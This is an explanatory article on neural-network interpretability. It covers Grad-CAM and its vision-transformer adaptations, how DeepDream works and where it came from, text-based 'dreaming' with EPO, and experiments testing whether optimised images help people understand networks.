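In any network, raising the logit of "airliner" doesn't change the Grad-CAM map for "boxer", provided that the boxer's own logit and gradients stay the same. Shrinking all the boxer's gradients by a factor of a thousand also leaves the displayed map unchanged. So the map can show where the network would locate a boxer, but it is no evidence that the network gave "boxer" a high probability. This is useful for finding objects but a drawback when explaining a prediction. The guided backpropagation pictures had the same weakness with the altered panda.

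Keeping the unscaled values helps with part of the problem. Selvaraju and colleagues did this in a version of the pointing game, a test of whether the brightest point of a map lies on the named object. They computed maps for a network's five top-ranked classes and rejected any class whose map had a largest value below a threshold. Rejecting a class absent from the photograph counted as a hit. Grad-CAM was right in 70.58% of cases, compared with 60.30% for an earlier method, c-MWP. The figure combines correct rejections with correct locations, so it doesn't show how well the threshold worked by itself. Someone also has to choose the threshold, and a value that suits one network may not suit another.

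A threshold would not help with the airliner if the boxer's logit had stayed high. That calls for a comparison between the classes. One way to get it is to apply Grad-CAM to the logarithm of the boxer's probability instead of its logit. The gradient of the logarithm is

∇ log p(boxer) = ∇S(boxer) − Σ p(c) · ∇S(c),

where S is a logit and the sum runs over all classes c. With "airliner" at 0.9999, this is almost exactly the boxer's gradient minus the airliner's. Without the final ReLU, the negative regions of the resulting map would suggest where the airliner gained its lead. The price is a map that is harder to read, because a region can be bright either for supporting the boxer or for counting against the airliner.

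### What stands in for a feature map in a vision transformer?

The standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, divides an image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and represents each patch with a token, which is a long list of numbers. An extra token, the class token, doesn't correspond to any patch. In each of 12 blocks, several parallel attention heads mix information between the tokens, and then a small feedforward network processes each token separately. The classifier takes only the final class token as input.

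Nothing here corresponds exactly to a convolutional feature map. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, set out what a researcher has to decide before computing a map:

- Which block to use, and which quantity inside it. They list six candidates, including the tokens before attention, the attention weights themselves and the output of the feedforward network.
- Which gradients supply the weights. These can be the gradients of the patch tokens, averaged as in ordinary Grad-CAM, or the gradient of the class token alone.
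- Which output to differentiate. It may be a class logit, a probability or, in a model that also handles text, a score for how well an image matches a sentence.
- How to combine the attention heads, if the chosen quantity has a separate version for each. Adding the heads before the ReLU gives a different map from adding them afterwards.
- How to get back to an image. Usually this means discarding the class token and arranging the remaining 196 values in a 14-by-14 grid, in the order in which the network took in the patches.

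Twelve blocks, six quantities and two kinds of weight already make 144 combinations. Wall and colleagues computed such maps for a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which the network had labelled correctly. Some maps concentrated on the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. They don't present this single image as a benchmark, but it shows that a person could choose a convincing map from many without changing the network or the class.

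The usual choice of layer for convolutional networks is a poor guide for vision transformers. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, but the last block of a vision transformer can give an almost blank map. After that block's attention step, the patch tokens can no longer affect the classifier's output, so their gradients are zero. Maps from the middle blocks often look better.

Even a correct map of the tokens may not show where the evidence is in the image. A single attention step can carry information from any patch to any other, so the value at a patch's position in a late block may depend on something at the opposite edge of the image. Enlarging a coarse map causes a less extreme form of the same mismatch.

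Wall and colleagues then examined how other researchers had handled these decisions. In April 2026 they searched for papers that combined Grad-CAM with vision transformers, kept about 550 from three large collections of publications and found that 175 of them actually applied Grad-CAM or a close relative. They sorted the 175 by the basis each gave for its method:

| Basis for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers | Share |
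|---|---|---|
| Cited only the original Grad-CAM or variants for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Justified the adaptation or said which earlier adaptation it used | 26 | 15% |
| Cited a suitable adaptation without saying that it used it | 18 | 10% |
| Cited only a software library | 17 | 10% |
| Cited nothing on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

These counts cover citations and justifications, so a paper outside the 26 could still have stated the layer or output it used. But Wall and colleagues report that most of the 175 papers did not fully describe their method in mathematics or code. They found 13 distinct adaptations among the 26, and several were described without specifying exactly where in the block the values came from.

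In 135 of the papers, Grad-CAM only supplied illustrations. Another 23 used the maps as part of a larger system, for example to suggest an object's outline, and 17 used them for measurements. In these 40 papers, an unstated choice of Grad-CAM version can affect the results as well as the pictures. Leaving the version unstated also weakens claims that a new method beats "Grad-CAM" on transformers, since the comparison may involve only one of many versions. Wall and colleagues ask researchers to say which version they used, but do not recommend one.

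### How much the choices matter

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, do specify their choices. Their method, BiCAM, uses the last 8 of the 12 blocks. In each block and attention head, it gives patch i the value

aᵢ · (vᵢ · w),

where aᵢ is the attention that the class token pays to the patch, vᵢ is the list of numbers the patch passes on, and w is the gradient of the class logit with respect to the class token's output from that head. BiCAM adds up the heads and blocks, drops the class token and arranges the results in a grid. It has no ReLU, so the evidence against a class remains visible. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, a map for the elephant marks the zebra as negative, and a map for the zebra does the reverse.

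Su and Luo also tested different settings on PASCAL VOC without changing the network. The positive parts of the maps overlapped the true objects by 37.0% with 8 blocks, 28.4% with all 12 and 14.9% with only the last one. Lowering the temperature, a setting that evens out the attention weights, from 2 to 1 made a larger difference, reducing the overlap from 37.0% to 10.5%. Some of this drop may come from the fixed brightness threshold they used to turn maps into outlines, because sharply peaked maps have few points above it.

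A temperature of 1 corresponds to the attention weights that the network used. The patch values in each head then add up to the class token's output multiplied by its gradient, much as HiResCAM's entries add up to a score. Su and Luo chose a temperature of 2 because it located objects best, but at that setting the values no longer add up this way, so they don't correspond exactly to the network's own calculation. On a test of faithfulness that removed patches in order of importance and recorded the effect on the prediction, the two settings scored almost the same, 0.447 at a temperature of 1 and 0.463 at 2. A temperature of 3 did better than either, at 0.490, although its overlap with objects was only 20.6%.

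Keeping the negative values may also reveal alterations like the one that produced the airliner. Su and Luo divided the total positive value in each map by the total negative value. In photographs containing objects of at least two classes, three kinds of adversarial attack raised this ratio by an average of 0.46 to 0.79. A detector based on the change achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.84, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. However, calculating the change requires both the original and the altered photograph, so somebody who receives only the altered one can't do it. Su and Luo have not yet compared the detector with other adversarial attack detectors or tested it against an attacker who knows about it.

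## How does DeepDream make its pictures?

DeepDream changes a photograph in small steps to increase the activations in a chosen layer of the network. CAM and Grad-CAM only lay a heatmap over the photograph.

### From a late-night experiment to public code

Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google in Zurich, made the first DeepDream pictures in May 2015. He told Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, that he started the experiment at two in the morning after waking from a nightmare. He wanted a network to add detail to a photograph, as in super-resolution, which turns a small image into a larger and sharper one, but the network added details he didn't expect.

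Miller's article *DeepDream* dates the night of the discovery to 18 May, although Bailey reproduces a picture dated 16 May. According to Miller, Mordvintsev worked on filtering spam and pornography out of search results, and neural networks were a side project. He made his first picture from a photograph of a cat, which came out with extra eyes on its head and haunches and dog-like features all over its body.

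Google published the technique on 18 June in a blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), *Inceptionism*. The title refers to Inception, the network design to which GoogLeNet belongs. Two weeks later, Google released the code with a second post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), *DeepDream*. The code came in a notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, which combines short programs with explanations and results. Users could supply their own image and choose the layer, the number of steps and how far to zoom in. Google archived the code's repository, *deepdream*, in December 2023.

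### Two techniques in one post

The Inceptionism post describes two techniques. The first makes a picture of a chosen class, such as "banana", by starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step to strengthen the network's response for that class. Mordvintsev and colleagues report that this doesn't work well by itself, but does work when the image is constrained to have similar statistics to natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. This is the activation maximisation used by Erhan and colleagues and by Simonyan and colleagues, with a stronger constraint to make the images look natural.

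The second technique, DeepDream proper, starts from a photograph. The user picks a layer but no class or unit, and each step changes the image to strengthen whatever patterns the layer detects in it. This creates a feedback loop. If part of a cloud slightly resembles a bird, one step makes it more bird-like, the layer then responds more strongly to the bird, and the next step strengthens it further.

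Many researchers use the name DeepDream both for exaggerating patterns in a photograph and for searching from noise for an image that strongly activates one unit. *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024), for example, defines "deep dreaming" as updating the input instead of the network's parameters, usually to maximise one class. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) likewise lists DeepDream among activation maximisation techniques. The difference matters when interpreting the pictures, because the two methods show different things about the network.

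### One step of the algorithm

The notebook uses a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. Leaving out two refinements for now, each step works as follows:

1. Run the image forward as far as the chosen layer. Let a be the list of all the activations there, across every feature map and position.
2. Take as the objective half the squared length of that list, L = ½‖a‖² = ½ Σₖ aₖ².
3. Start the backward pass. The rate at which L changes with aₖ is aₖ itself, so the signal to send back is simply the layer's own activations.
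4. Continue with ordinary backpropagation to the pixels, which gives the gradient g.
5. Divide g by the average absolute value of its entries, multiply it by a step size of 1.5 and add it to the image. On a scale from 0 to 255, the average pixel value therefore changes by 1.5.
6. Cut off any values that fall outside the permitted range, and repeat.

The notebook describes its objective as the length ‖a‖, not half its square. The gradient of the length is a/‖a‖, which points in the same direction as a, the gradient of half the square. Step 5 removes the difference in size.

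In the toy network, the photograph (1, 2) gives the activations (3, 1, 0), so L is 5. Unit 1 has the weights (1, 1) and unit 2 has (−1, 1). The gradient is therefore

3·(1, 1) + 1·(−1, 1) = (2, 4).

Adding 0.1 times this gradient to the image changes it to (1.2, 2.4). The activations become (3.6, 1.2, 0), and L rises to 7.2. Unit 1, which was already the strongest, gains the most (0.6), while unit 2 gains 0.2. Unit 3 was off and stays off, because an activation of zero contributes nothing to the gradient. In a larger network, a unit that is off can still switch on when the image changes to strengthen other units.

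The square in the objective favours strong activations. TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, a tutorial for a later Google software library, instead maximises the average activation, which sends the same signal to every unit in the layer. The next table compares both objectives with activation maximisation of unit 2 alone. For simplicity, it uses the sum of the activations instead of their average, and the step in every row is 0.1 times the gradient.

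| Objective | Signal after the ReLU | Gradient | New image | New activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared length | (3, 1, 0) | (2, 4) | (1.2, 2.4) | (3.6, 1.2, 0) |
| Sum of the activations | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2.2) | (3.2, 1.2, 0) |
| Unit 2 alone | (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0.9, 2.1) | (3, 1.2, 0) |

Unit 2 rises to 1.2 in every row. What differs is how much of everything else in the image grows with it.

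### Why the starting photograph matters

In activation maximisation, the user chooses in advance what to look for. If the target is unit 2, the method maximises that unit's value before the ReLU. The gradient of that value is (−1, 1) at every image, so the search moves in the same direction wherever it begins. DeepDream's direction depends on the image. If the photograph is (2, 1), unit 2 is off and the gradient is 3·(1, 1) = (3, 3), so DeepDream brightens both pixels equally and unit 2 stays off. At the blank image (0, 0), the toy network's activations are all zero, so DeepDream has nothing to strengthen and the image doesn't change.

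Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, put DeepDream, activation maximisation and a third technique, inversion, into one framework. They call their version of DeepDream caricaturisation. It starts from a photograph and maximises

Σₖ aₖ · āₖ,

where aₖ is the current activation of unit k and āₖ is its activation for the original photograph, with any negative value set to zero. Putting a 1 for one unit and 0 for all the others in place of the āₖ turns this into activation maximisation. Mahendran and Vedaldi also penalise very large pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

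Apart from these penalties, caricaturisation's first step has the same direction as the notebook's. Later steps can differ because caricaturisation keeps using the original activations as weights, while the notebook uses the current ones. A pattern that first appears partway through the notebook's run can therefore start to strengthen itself, even if the photograph contained no trace of it.

Inversion starts from noise and adjusts the image until a layer's activations match those for a given photograph. Miller credits Oxford research on inversion as a forerunner of DeepDream, and says Mordvintsev's new idea was to hold the network's connections fixed and change the image. But Mahendran and Vedaldi, who worked at Oxford, also do this in inversion. DeepDream differs from inversion in its objective. For the toy network, inversion would stop when the activations reached (3, 1, 0), while DeepDream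 starts with those activations and makes them larger.

### Working at several sizes

The notebook adds two refinements. One is to work on several copies of the photograph in turn, from the smallest to the largest. It uses four sizes by default, which it calls octaves, and takes ten steps at each. Each copy is 1.4 times as wide and as high as the one before. The example photograph, of the sky, is 1024 pixels wide and 575 high, so its smallest copy is about 373 by 210 pixels.

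Each unit in a layer responds to a patch of a fixed size in pixels. A patch 100 pixels wide covers more than a quarter of the smallest copy's width but only a tenth of the full image's. Steps on the small copy therefore produce shapes that are large relative to the scene, and steps on the larger copies fill in finer detail. The TensorFlow tutorial first runs the method at a single size, and one fault it lists in the result is that all the patterns seem to have the same scale.

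Between sizes, the notebook subtracts the shrunken photograph from the altered one to find what the steps have added. It enlarges only this added detail and adds it to the next copy of the photograph, so the photograph keeps its own fine detail. TensorFlow's simpler version enlarges the whole altered image, so any detail lost in the first shrinking doesn't come back.

### Shifting the image at random

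The other refinement is jitter. Before each step, the notebook shifts the image by a random amount of up to 32 pixels in each direction, and pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. It then computes and applies the step and shifts the image back.

Max-pooling adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient, and this pattern is tied to the pixel grid. Without jitter, the same pixels would get too large a change at every step and the errors would add up. Jitter shifts the image so that the errors fall on different pixels each time, while mostly preserving shapes that the layer really responds to. Mahendran and Vedaldi adopted jitter for activation maximisation and found that it gave larger and crisper shapes for AlexNet's "tree frog" class.

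TensorFlow's tutorial uses random shifts for another purpose, to prevent visible seams in very large images. Such an image needs too much memory to process at once, so the program divides it into tiles and computes a gradient for each. The shifts move the borders between tiles from step to step.

### Zooming without end

The notebook can also feed DeepDream its own output. It runs the full procedure, enlarges the central 95% of the result to full size and runs the procedure again, saving each result as a video frame. After 100 zooms, the image covers what was originally a strip about 6 pixels wide, so almost everything visible comes from the network. According to the notebook, starting from random noise works just as well.

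The sequence never settles on one picture, because every zoom enlarges existing patterns and makes room for new detail inside them. Some patterns return more often than others. According to the notebook, these may be basins of attraction, meaning many different starting images lead to them.

### Guiding the result with a second image

To get more varied pictures, the notebook offers a version that uses a second image as a guide. It runs the guide through the network and stores the activations at every position of the chosen layer. For each position in the main image, it then finds the guide position whose activations have the largest dot product with the main image's, and backpropagates those guide activations instead of the main image's own.

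Suppose a layer has two feature maps, with values of 3 and 1 at some position in the photograph. Plain DeepDream would send back (3, 1) and mostly strengthen the first pattern. Now suppose the guide contains positions with the values (1, 4) and (2, 0). Their dot products with (3, 1) are 7 and 6, so the method picks (1, 4) and mostly strengthens the second pattern. The photograph still influences which part of the guide is used at each position, but the guide determines the proportions in which the patterns are strengthened. In the notebook's example, the guide is a photograph of flowers and the main image is the sky.

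### From strokes to whole objects

The choice of layer has the most visible effect on the result. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that lower layers tend to produce strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers produce complex shapes or whole objects. In the notebook's example, using a low layer enhances the edges and textures of the sky photograph and makes it look like an impressionist painting, while using a higher layer adds more complex details.

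Mahendran and Vedaldi followed the progression through the layers of one network, VGG-M, using a photograph of a red fox. The first block of layers only made the colours more saturated. The worked step on the toy network had a similar effect, since it multiplied both pixels by 1.2 and added no new pattern. The second convolutional layer brought out long, straight structures, the fourth brought out round ones, and the fifth emphasised the fox's head. The fully connected layers produced mixtures of fox heads, including several in the background, where the photograph had none.

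The photograph also affects which objects appear. In pictures made by Mordvintsev and colleagues, horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves.

DeepDream's pictures also depend on the images the network was trained on. Mordvintsev told Bailey that so many of the pictures contain dogs because ImageNet has 120 categories of dog breeds. Networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, tend to produce buildings and landscapes instead. The artist Mario Klingemann trained a network on album covers, with "skull" as one of the categories, and found that DeepDream then turned almost any face into a skull. He also switched off selected activations, which produced unusual textures.

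### Better constraints for image networks

*Feature Visualization*, a later Google paper, builds on DeepDream. It credits the 2015 work with introducing jitter and the use of several image sizes. It lists DeepDream's objective, a layer's squared activations, as one of several, suited to studying a layer as a whole. Most of the paper's own pictures maximise the activation of a single feature map.

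Blurring the image at each step of the search suppresses noise, but also real edges. Olah and colleagues instead describe the image as a sum of waves, scaled so that coarse and fine waves carry equal energy, and adjust the strengths of the waves. They also separate the colours, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together. Both changes affect which direction is steepest, and so which of many good images the search reaches, but they don't affect which images are best.

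*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced Lucid, a software library that produces both feature visualisations and DeepDream pictures. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* changes the target of the search by maximising a direction in a layer's activations that stands for a human concept, and shows the resulting patterns for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies.

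*SALVE* (2025) searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen feature of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activations with a few active features out of a large set. The search starts from noise, penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and randomly transforms the image before each step. These transformations extend the idea of DeepDream's jitter, but the method is activation maximisation because it targets a chosen feature and doesn't use a photograph.

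### Dreaming in text

This method is harder to apply to language models because text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A pixel can become 1% brighter, but no token is 1% of the way from "dog" to "cat". A search can adjust the continuous lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but it must then replace each list with the nearest real token. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that this replacement can lose much of the activation, and that a 2018 attempt on the language model BERT failed.

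Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), searches over real tokens. It looks for the text t that maximises

f(t) − λ · C(t),

where f is the activation of a chosen unit and C is the text's average cross-entropy, which is high when a language model gives the actual next tokens a low probability. The penalty serves the same purpose as a constraint towards natural images. A small λ allows gibberish that excites the unit strongly, and a large one favours fluent text.

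EPO maintains eight texts at once, one for each value of λ. It uses the gradient only to shortlist 512 promising tokens for each position. In each round, it makes 32 variants of every text by swapping one token for another from that position's shortlist, runs the model on all the variants and keeps the best one for each λ. After 300 rounds, the user can choose among texts that range from fluent to strongly activating.

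Thompson and colleagues tried this on Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. One unit responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", and the search also found the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "ie for example". The texts produced by the search activated the unit more strongly than the best examples of similar fluency from 500 million tokens of ordinary text.

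The search was unreliable. Across 60 runs that started from different random texts, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Many unrelated texts also activated the unit moderately, so the strongest examples do not show everything it responds to. Another unit's texts remained hard to interpret. Thompson and colleagues also maximised random directions in the model's activations, accepting only reasonably fluent texts. In that test, scanning 100 million tokens of ordinary text did slightly better than EPO.

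*ContextBench* (2025) cites the Inceptionism post as an inspiration and provides a standard set of tests for methods that change a text to activate a chosen feature while keeping the text fluent. *ADAPT* (2026) searches for texts that maximise single sparse-autoencoder features in Google's Gemma models. Although Thompson and colleagues call their technique dreaming, it aims at a target chosen in advance, as do these two later works and the banana pictures.

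## What can a DeepDream picture tell us about a network?

In the Inceptionism post, Mordvintsev and colleagues claimed that optimised pictures can reveal whether a network has learned the wrong thing, and that DeepDream gives a "qualitative sense" of how abstract a layer's patterns are. Their best-known example of a learning mistake is a picture of a dumbbell with an arm attached, but they didn't make that picture with DeepDream itself.

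### The dumbbell with an arm

A network that recognises forks should learn that a fork has a handle and two to four tines, and that its colour and size don't matter. Mordvintsev and colleagues used activation maximisation to check what a network had learned about a class. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells together with parts of a weightlifter's arm. The researchers suggested that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

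In *Dream Formulations and Deep Neural Networks*, the art historian Spratt (2018) credits the picture to the DeepDream algorithm and treats the suggested cause as established. But a DeepDream user chooses a layer rather than a class, so nothing would link an arm in a DeepDream picture to "dumbbell".

The dumbbell pictures suggest that an arm raises the network's score for "dumbbell", but they don't show that the network needs an arm to recognize one. Suppose a dumbbell adds 10 to the logit and an arm adds 2. The search will draw both, even if 10 is enough for the network to label a bare dumbbell correctly. Testing the network on photographs of dumbbells without arms, and of arms without dumbbells, would show whether it mislabels either. The post reports no such test, so the pictures are a good reason to look for a mistake but don't prove that there is one.

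### How abstract is a layer?

The claim about abstraction has more support. DeepDream produces strokes from low layers and whole objects from high ones. Zhu and Cangelosi found a similar progression when they maximised single channels of MobileNet, a small convolutional network. Early layers produced edges and fine textures, middle layers honeycombs, grids and spirals, and late layers fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. They started from random patterns, so the progression can't come from a starting photograph.

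Some of the progression from simple patterns in low layers to complex ones in high layers may come from the network's architecture. A unit in a low layer of a convolutional network depends on only a few pixels, so it can't respond to a whole dog whatever it has learned. This limit doesn't apply to a vision transformer, where attention connects distant patches from the first block onward. Zhu and Cangelosi still found dots and stripes in a vision transformer's first two layers and complex patterns spanning the image by the fifth, so the size of the area a unit depends on probably isn't the whole explanation. But they judged this by eye, and neither their pictures nor DeepDream's provide a scale for comparing how abstract layers are in different networks.

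### What goes into the picture

A single DeepDream picture isn't enough to tell us why a bird appeared in the sky. A cloud may have been shaped like a bird, the training images may have included many birds, or the user may have chosen a high layer and run many steps.

The easiest thing to see in a DeepDream picture is the influence of the training data, such as dogs from ImageNet or buildings from Places. In *Sensory Optimization*, Evans (2019) shows a plate of meatballs turned into dog heads and argues that the pictures reflect the distinctions that matter most for the network's task. We learn something about the network from this, but we could have guessed much the same from the list of training classes.

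Other cases are less certain. Spratt attributes the towers that DeepDream puts on horizons to training photographs of landscapes with buildings on the horizon. This is plausible, but testing it would require counting such photographs or retraining the network without them.

Starting from random noise removes the influence of the photograph, and Mordvintsev and colleagues describe the resulting picture as "purely the result of the neural network". However, the step size, jitter, zoom and choice of layer still affect which patterns grow. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises a similar concern about activation maximisation, where hand-designed constraints may introduce outside biases.

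Changing the photograph, the network or the settings one at a time helps to separate their effects. If the same pattern appears in many unrelated photographs, it probably comes from the network or the settings. If the pattern disappears when another network processes the same photographs with the same settings, the network is the more likely source.

### Why it cannot explain a classification

When DeepDream runs on a hidden layer, its calculation stops at that layer, so the weights that turn the layer's activations into class scores have no effect on the picture.

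In the toy network, swapping the weights of classes A and B would make the network choose B instead of A for the image (1, 2), but the DeepDream picture would stay the same. The DeepDream step also raises unit 2 from 1 to 1.2, although this unit counts against both classes. A pattern can therefore become prominent in the picture even if it made the network's answer less likely.

Olah and Satyanarayan write that DeepDream showed what was "interesting to the network", and that later pictures showed what individual neurons detect, but not how those neurons affect what the network does. They propose combining the pictures with attribution. For example, an optimised picture might suggest that a neuron detects floppy ears, and attribution might then show that its activity raises the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". This explanation relies on the picture to identify what the neuron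 detects, so it is no more reliable than the interpretation of the picture.

### Do optimised images help people predict a unit's response?

One way to test such an interpretation is to ask people to predict what will activate the unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) did this for feature maps throughout GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues or natural photographs from ImageNet.

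In the first experiment, with 10 participants, people chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. They were also more confident with natural images and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, people again did better with natural images, and those who knew convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. People also did not do significantly better on carefully selected feature maps than on random ones, so the result doesn't seem to come from an unlucky choice of units.

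Natural reference images may have an advantage because the test photographs are natural too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network handles natural images. The task was also deliberately easy, as one photograph in each pair came from the top of the feature map's activation range and the other from the bottom, so an accuracy of 82% doesn't mean that people could predict moderate activations.

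Defenders of synthetic images also argue that an optimised image should isolate what a unit responds to. In photographs, a dog's eyes usually appear with the rest of its face, so it is hard to tell whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the rest of the face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each. In one copy, a square patch covered the place where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, the place where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

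The study involved 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers. In the main comparison, 50 crowdworkers saw each type of reference image, nine at a time, and another 50 saw none.

| Study and task | Synthetic images | Natural images | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, same display | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
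| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, one strongly activating image | 64% | 73% | Not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered patches | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Synthetic images helped people predict the effect of covering a patch, but no more than natural photographs did. A mixture of five natural and four synthetic images was no better. Choosing the copy where the main object was more visible gave 63% accuracy without any knowledge of the unit. The two researchers did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers, so careless answers don't explain the small gains. One limitation is that the patch had a fixed size, so it could cover more or less than the part that mattered.

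### How networks process optimised images

These experiments measure what people learn from the pictures. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) instead examines how GoogLeNet itself processes them. It measures how similar the network's activations in each layer are for images optimised for its classes and for ordinary photographs. On its scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

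In the first two thirds of GoogLeNet, an optimised image of a class produced activations about as similar to those from photographs of that class as a photograph of something unrelated did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network can therefore respond strongly to both an optimised "cat" and a photographed cat even though they produce very different activations in earlier layers.

Optimised images have unusual colours and textures, so some difference in the early layers is to be expected. Geirhos and colleagues accept this but argue that if an optimised image explains how the network recognises a photograph, the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects, should respond similarly to both. They conclude that the optimised image doesn't explain this. The result is good evidence that the network processes the two kinds of image along different paths, but an optimised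 image could still correctly show one pattern that activates a unit.

Someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading while its behaviour on ordinary images hardly changes.

Their theoretical argument concerns what anyone can infer from a maximum. Suppose a person knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest values, and what those values are. Can the person predict its value for another input? Even for a weighted sum of two pixels, the answer can be no. Let both pixels range from 0 to 1 and consider two units:

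- f = 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2
- g = 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2

Both f and g have their lowest value, 0, at (0, 0) and their highest, 1, at (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical. But at (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1, so a person can't tell from the visualisations whether the unit is near its maximum or its minimum at that input.

Geirhos and colleagues prove similar results for neural networks, including trained ones. Without further knowledge of the function, no method of predicting its output from its maximum and minimum can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing halfway between them. The proof rules out only a guarantee, so it doesn't contradict the 82% accuracy of Borowski and colleagues' participants, who predicted responses to photographs. Trained networks may behave more regularly on photographs than in the worst case the proof allows.

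### What carries over to DeepDream

None of these experiments tested DeepDream pictures. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) treats DeepDream as activation maximisation extended to a group of neurons, so some of the evidence should apply to DeepDream too, but the differences between the two methods matter.

The experiments with people used images made for one feature map. DeepDream strengthens a whole layer at once, so its pictures should be even less useful for predicting one unit's response. The comparison of activations is harder to apply to DeepDream, because its pictures keep part of a real photograph and may stay closer to natural images in the early layers. The theoretical limit doesn't apply directly, since DeepDream usually stops long before it reaches a maximum, but the picture still doesn't show how the layer responds to other images.

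### The case for optimised images

As Geirhos and colleagues note, Olah and colleagues, who developed feature visualisation, wrote that the method would never give "a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself. To avoid relying on one picture, they produce several different images for each unit and compare them with real examples. This revealed that an apparent detector of dogs' heads responded mostly to fur.

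Zimmermann and colleagues' synthetic condition already used nine diverse images, and adding natural ones didn't improve people's predictions. Combining methods may still prevent bad mistakes about particular units, which an average over many units can hide. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images alongside real examples to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis. Confirming one requires a causal check, such as removing the supposed feature from photographs and measuring the unit's response.

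Researchers have also tried to improve the images. Zhu and Cangelosi describe one method that makes a separate image for each kind of thing that excites a unit. Another builds the image from waves, fixes their strengths to match those in natural photographs, and searches only over their positions. *A Distributional View* argues that methods that guide an image generator with text prompts lose information when they turn an image into words, and it proposes EnergyDPS as a replacement to avoid this loss.

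*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), another recent study, uses natural images instead. It asks people to describe the features that large vision models have learned, compares the descriptions with crops from the nine photographs that activate each feature most, and checks whether different people give similar descriptions. This avoids the strange appearance of optimised images, but makes it hard again to separate things that usually appear together in photographs.

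### DeepDream as art

An artist can use DeepDream without knowing whether its pictures explain the network. Olah and Satyanarayan write that the public code grew into "a small art movement". According to Spratt, DeepDream's popularity contributed to misunderstandings in the press, which described the pictures as a computer's hallucinations.

Long runs produce the familiar hybrid animals, but Evans also describes a subtler use in Ambrosi's series *Dreamscapes*, where each picture looks almost like the original from a distance and shows dense detail close up. Evans uses DeepDream to support a theory of human art. The networks learned to recognise objects almost entirely from photographs, yet gradient ascent on them produces caricatures and abstract forms. He argues that people could similarly have invented art without a special instinct for it, by adjusting objects to excite their ordinary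 visual abilities. He acknowledges that DeepDream pictures lack overall coherence, emotional expression and variety.

Wyse (2019), in *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks*, compares DeepDream to apophenia, the human tendency to see meaningful patterns in unrelated things. DeepDream amplifies what a network has learned, whereas a more recent art project, *Echoes of the Prior* (2026), damages a network's learned weights to portray forgetting.

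### The Hallucination Machine

Psychedelic drugs affect the rest of the body and mind as well as vision, which makes their visual effects hard to study separately. In *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues (2017) used DeepDream to produce hallucination-like images without a drug. They filmed panoramic video on a university campus, applied DeepDream to every frame and showed the result in a virtual reality headset, where participants could look around freely. They used a high layer of the network to produce object-like patterns, and carried the patterns over from one frame to the next to prevent flicker.

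In the first experiment, 12 people watched both the altered and the original video, and after each they answered a questionnaire about their experience. Their answers differed on ten questions, including those about patterns, vividness, strangeness and the sense of space. Suzuki and colleagues then compared the answers for the altered video with those of 15 people who had received psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, in an earlier study. The answers were broadly similar, though people rated the video as less intense. The similarity is only suggestive, because no one had tried both and the data for most questions were too weak to show whether the two groups differed.

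The second experiment tested whether the images also distort the sense of time, as psychedelic drugs often do. While watching, 22 people held down a mouse button for what they judged to be one, two or four seconds. Suzuki and colleagues excluded one person whose answers ran in the wrong order, and found that the altered video made no difference to the others' intervals. This suggests that vivid visual changes aren't enough to distort the sense of time, and that the drugs may do so through their other effects.

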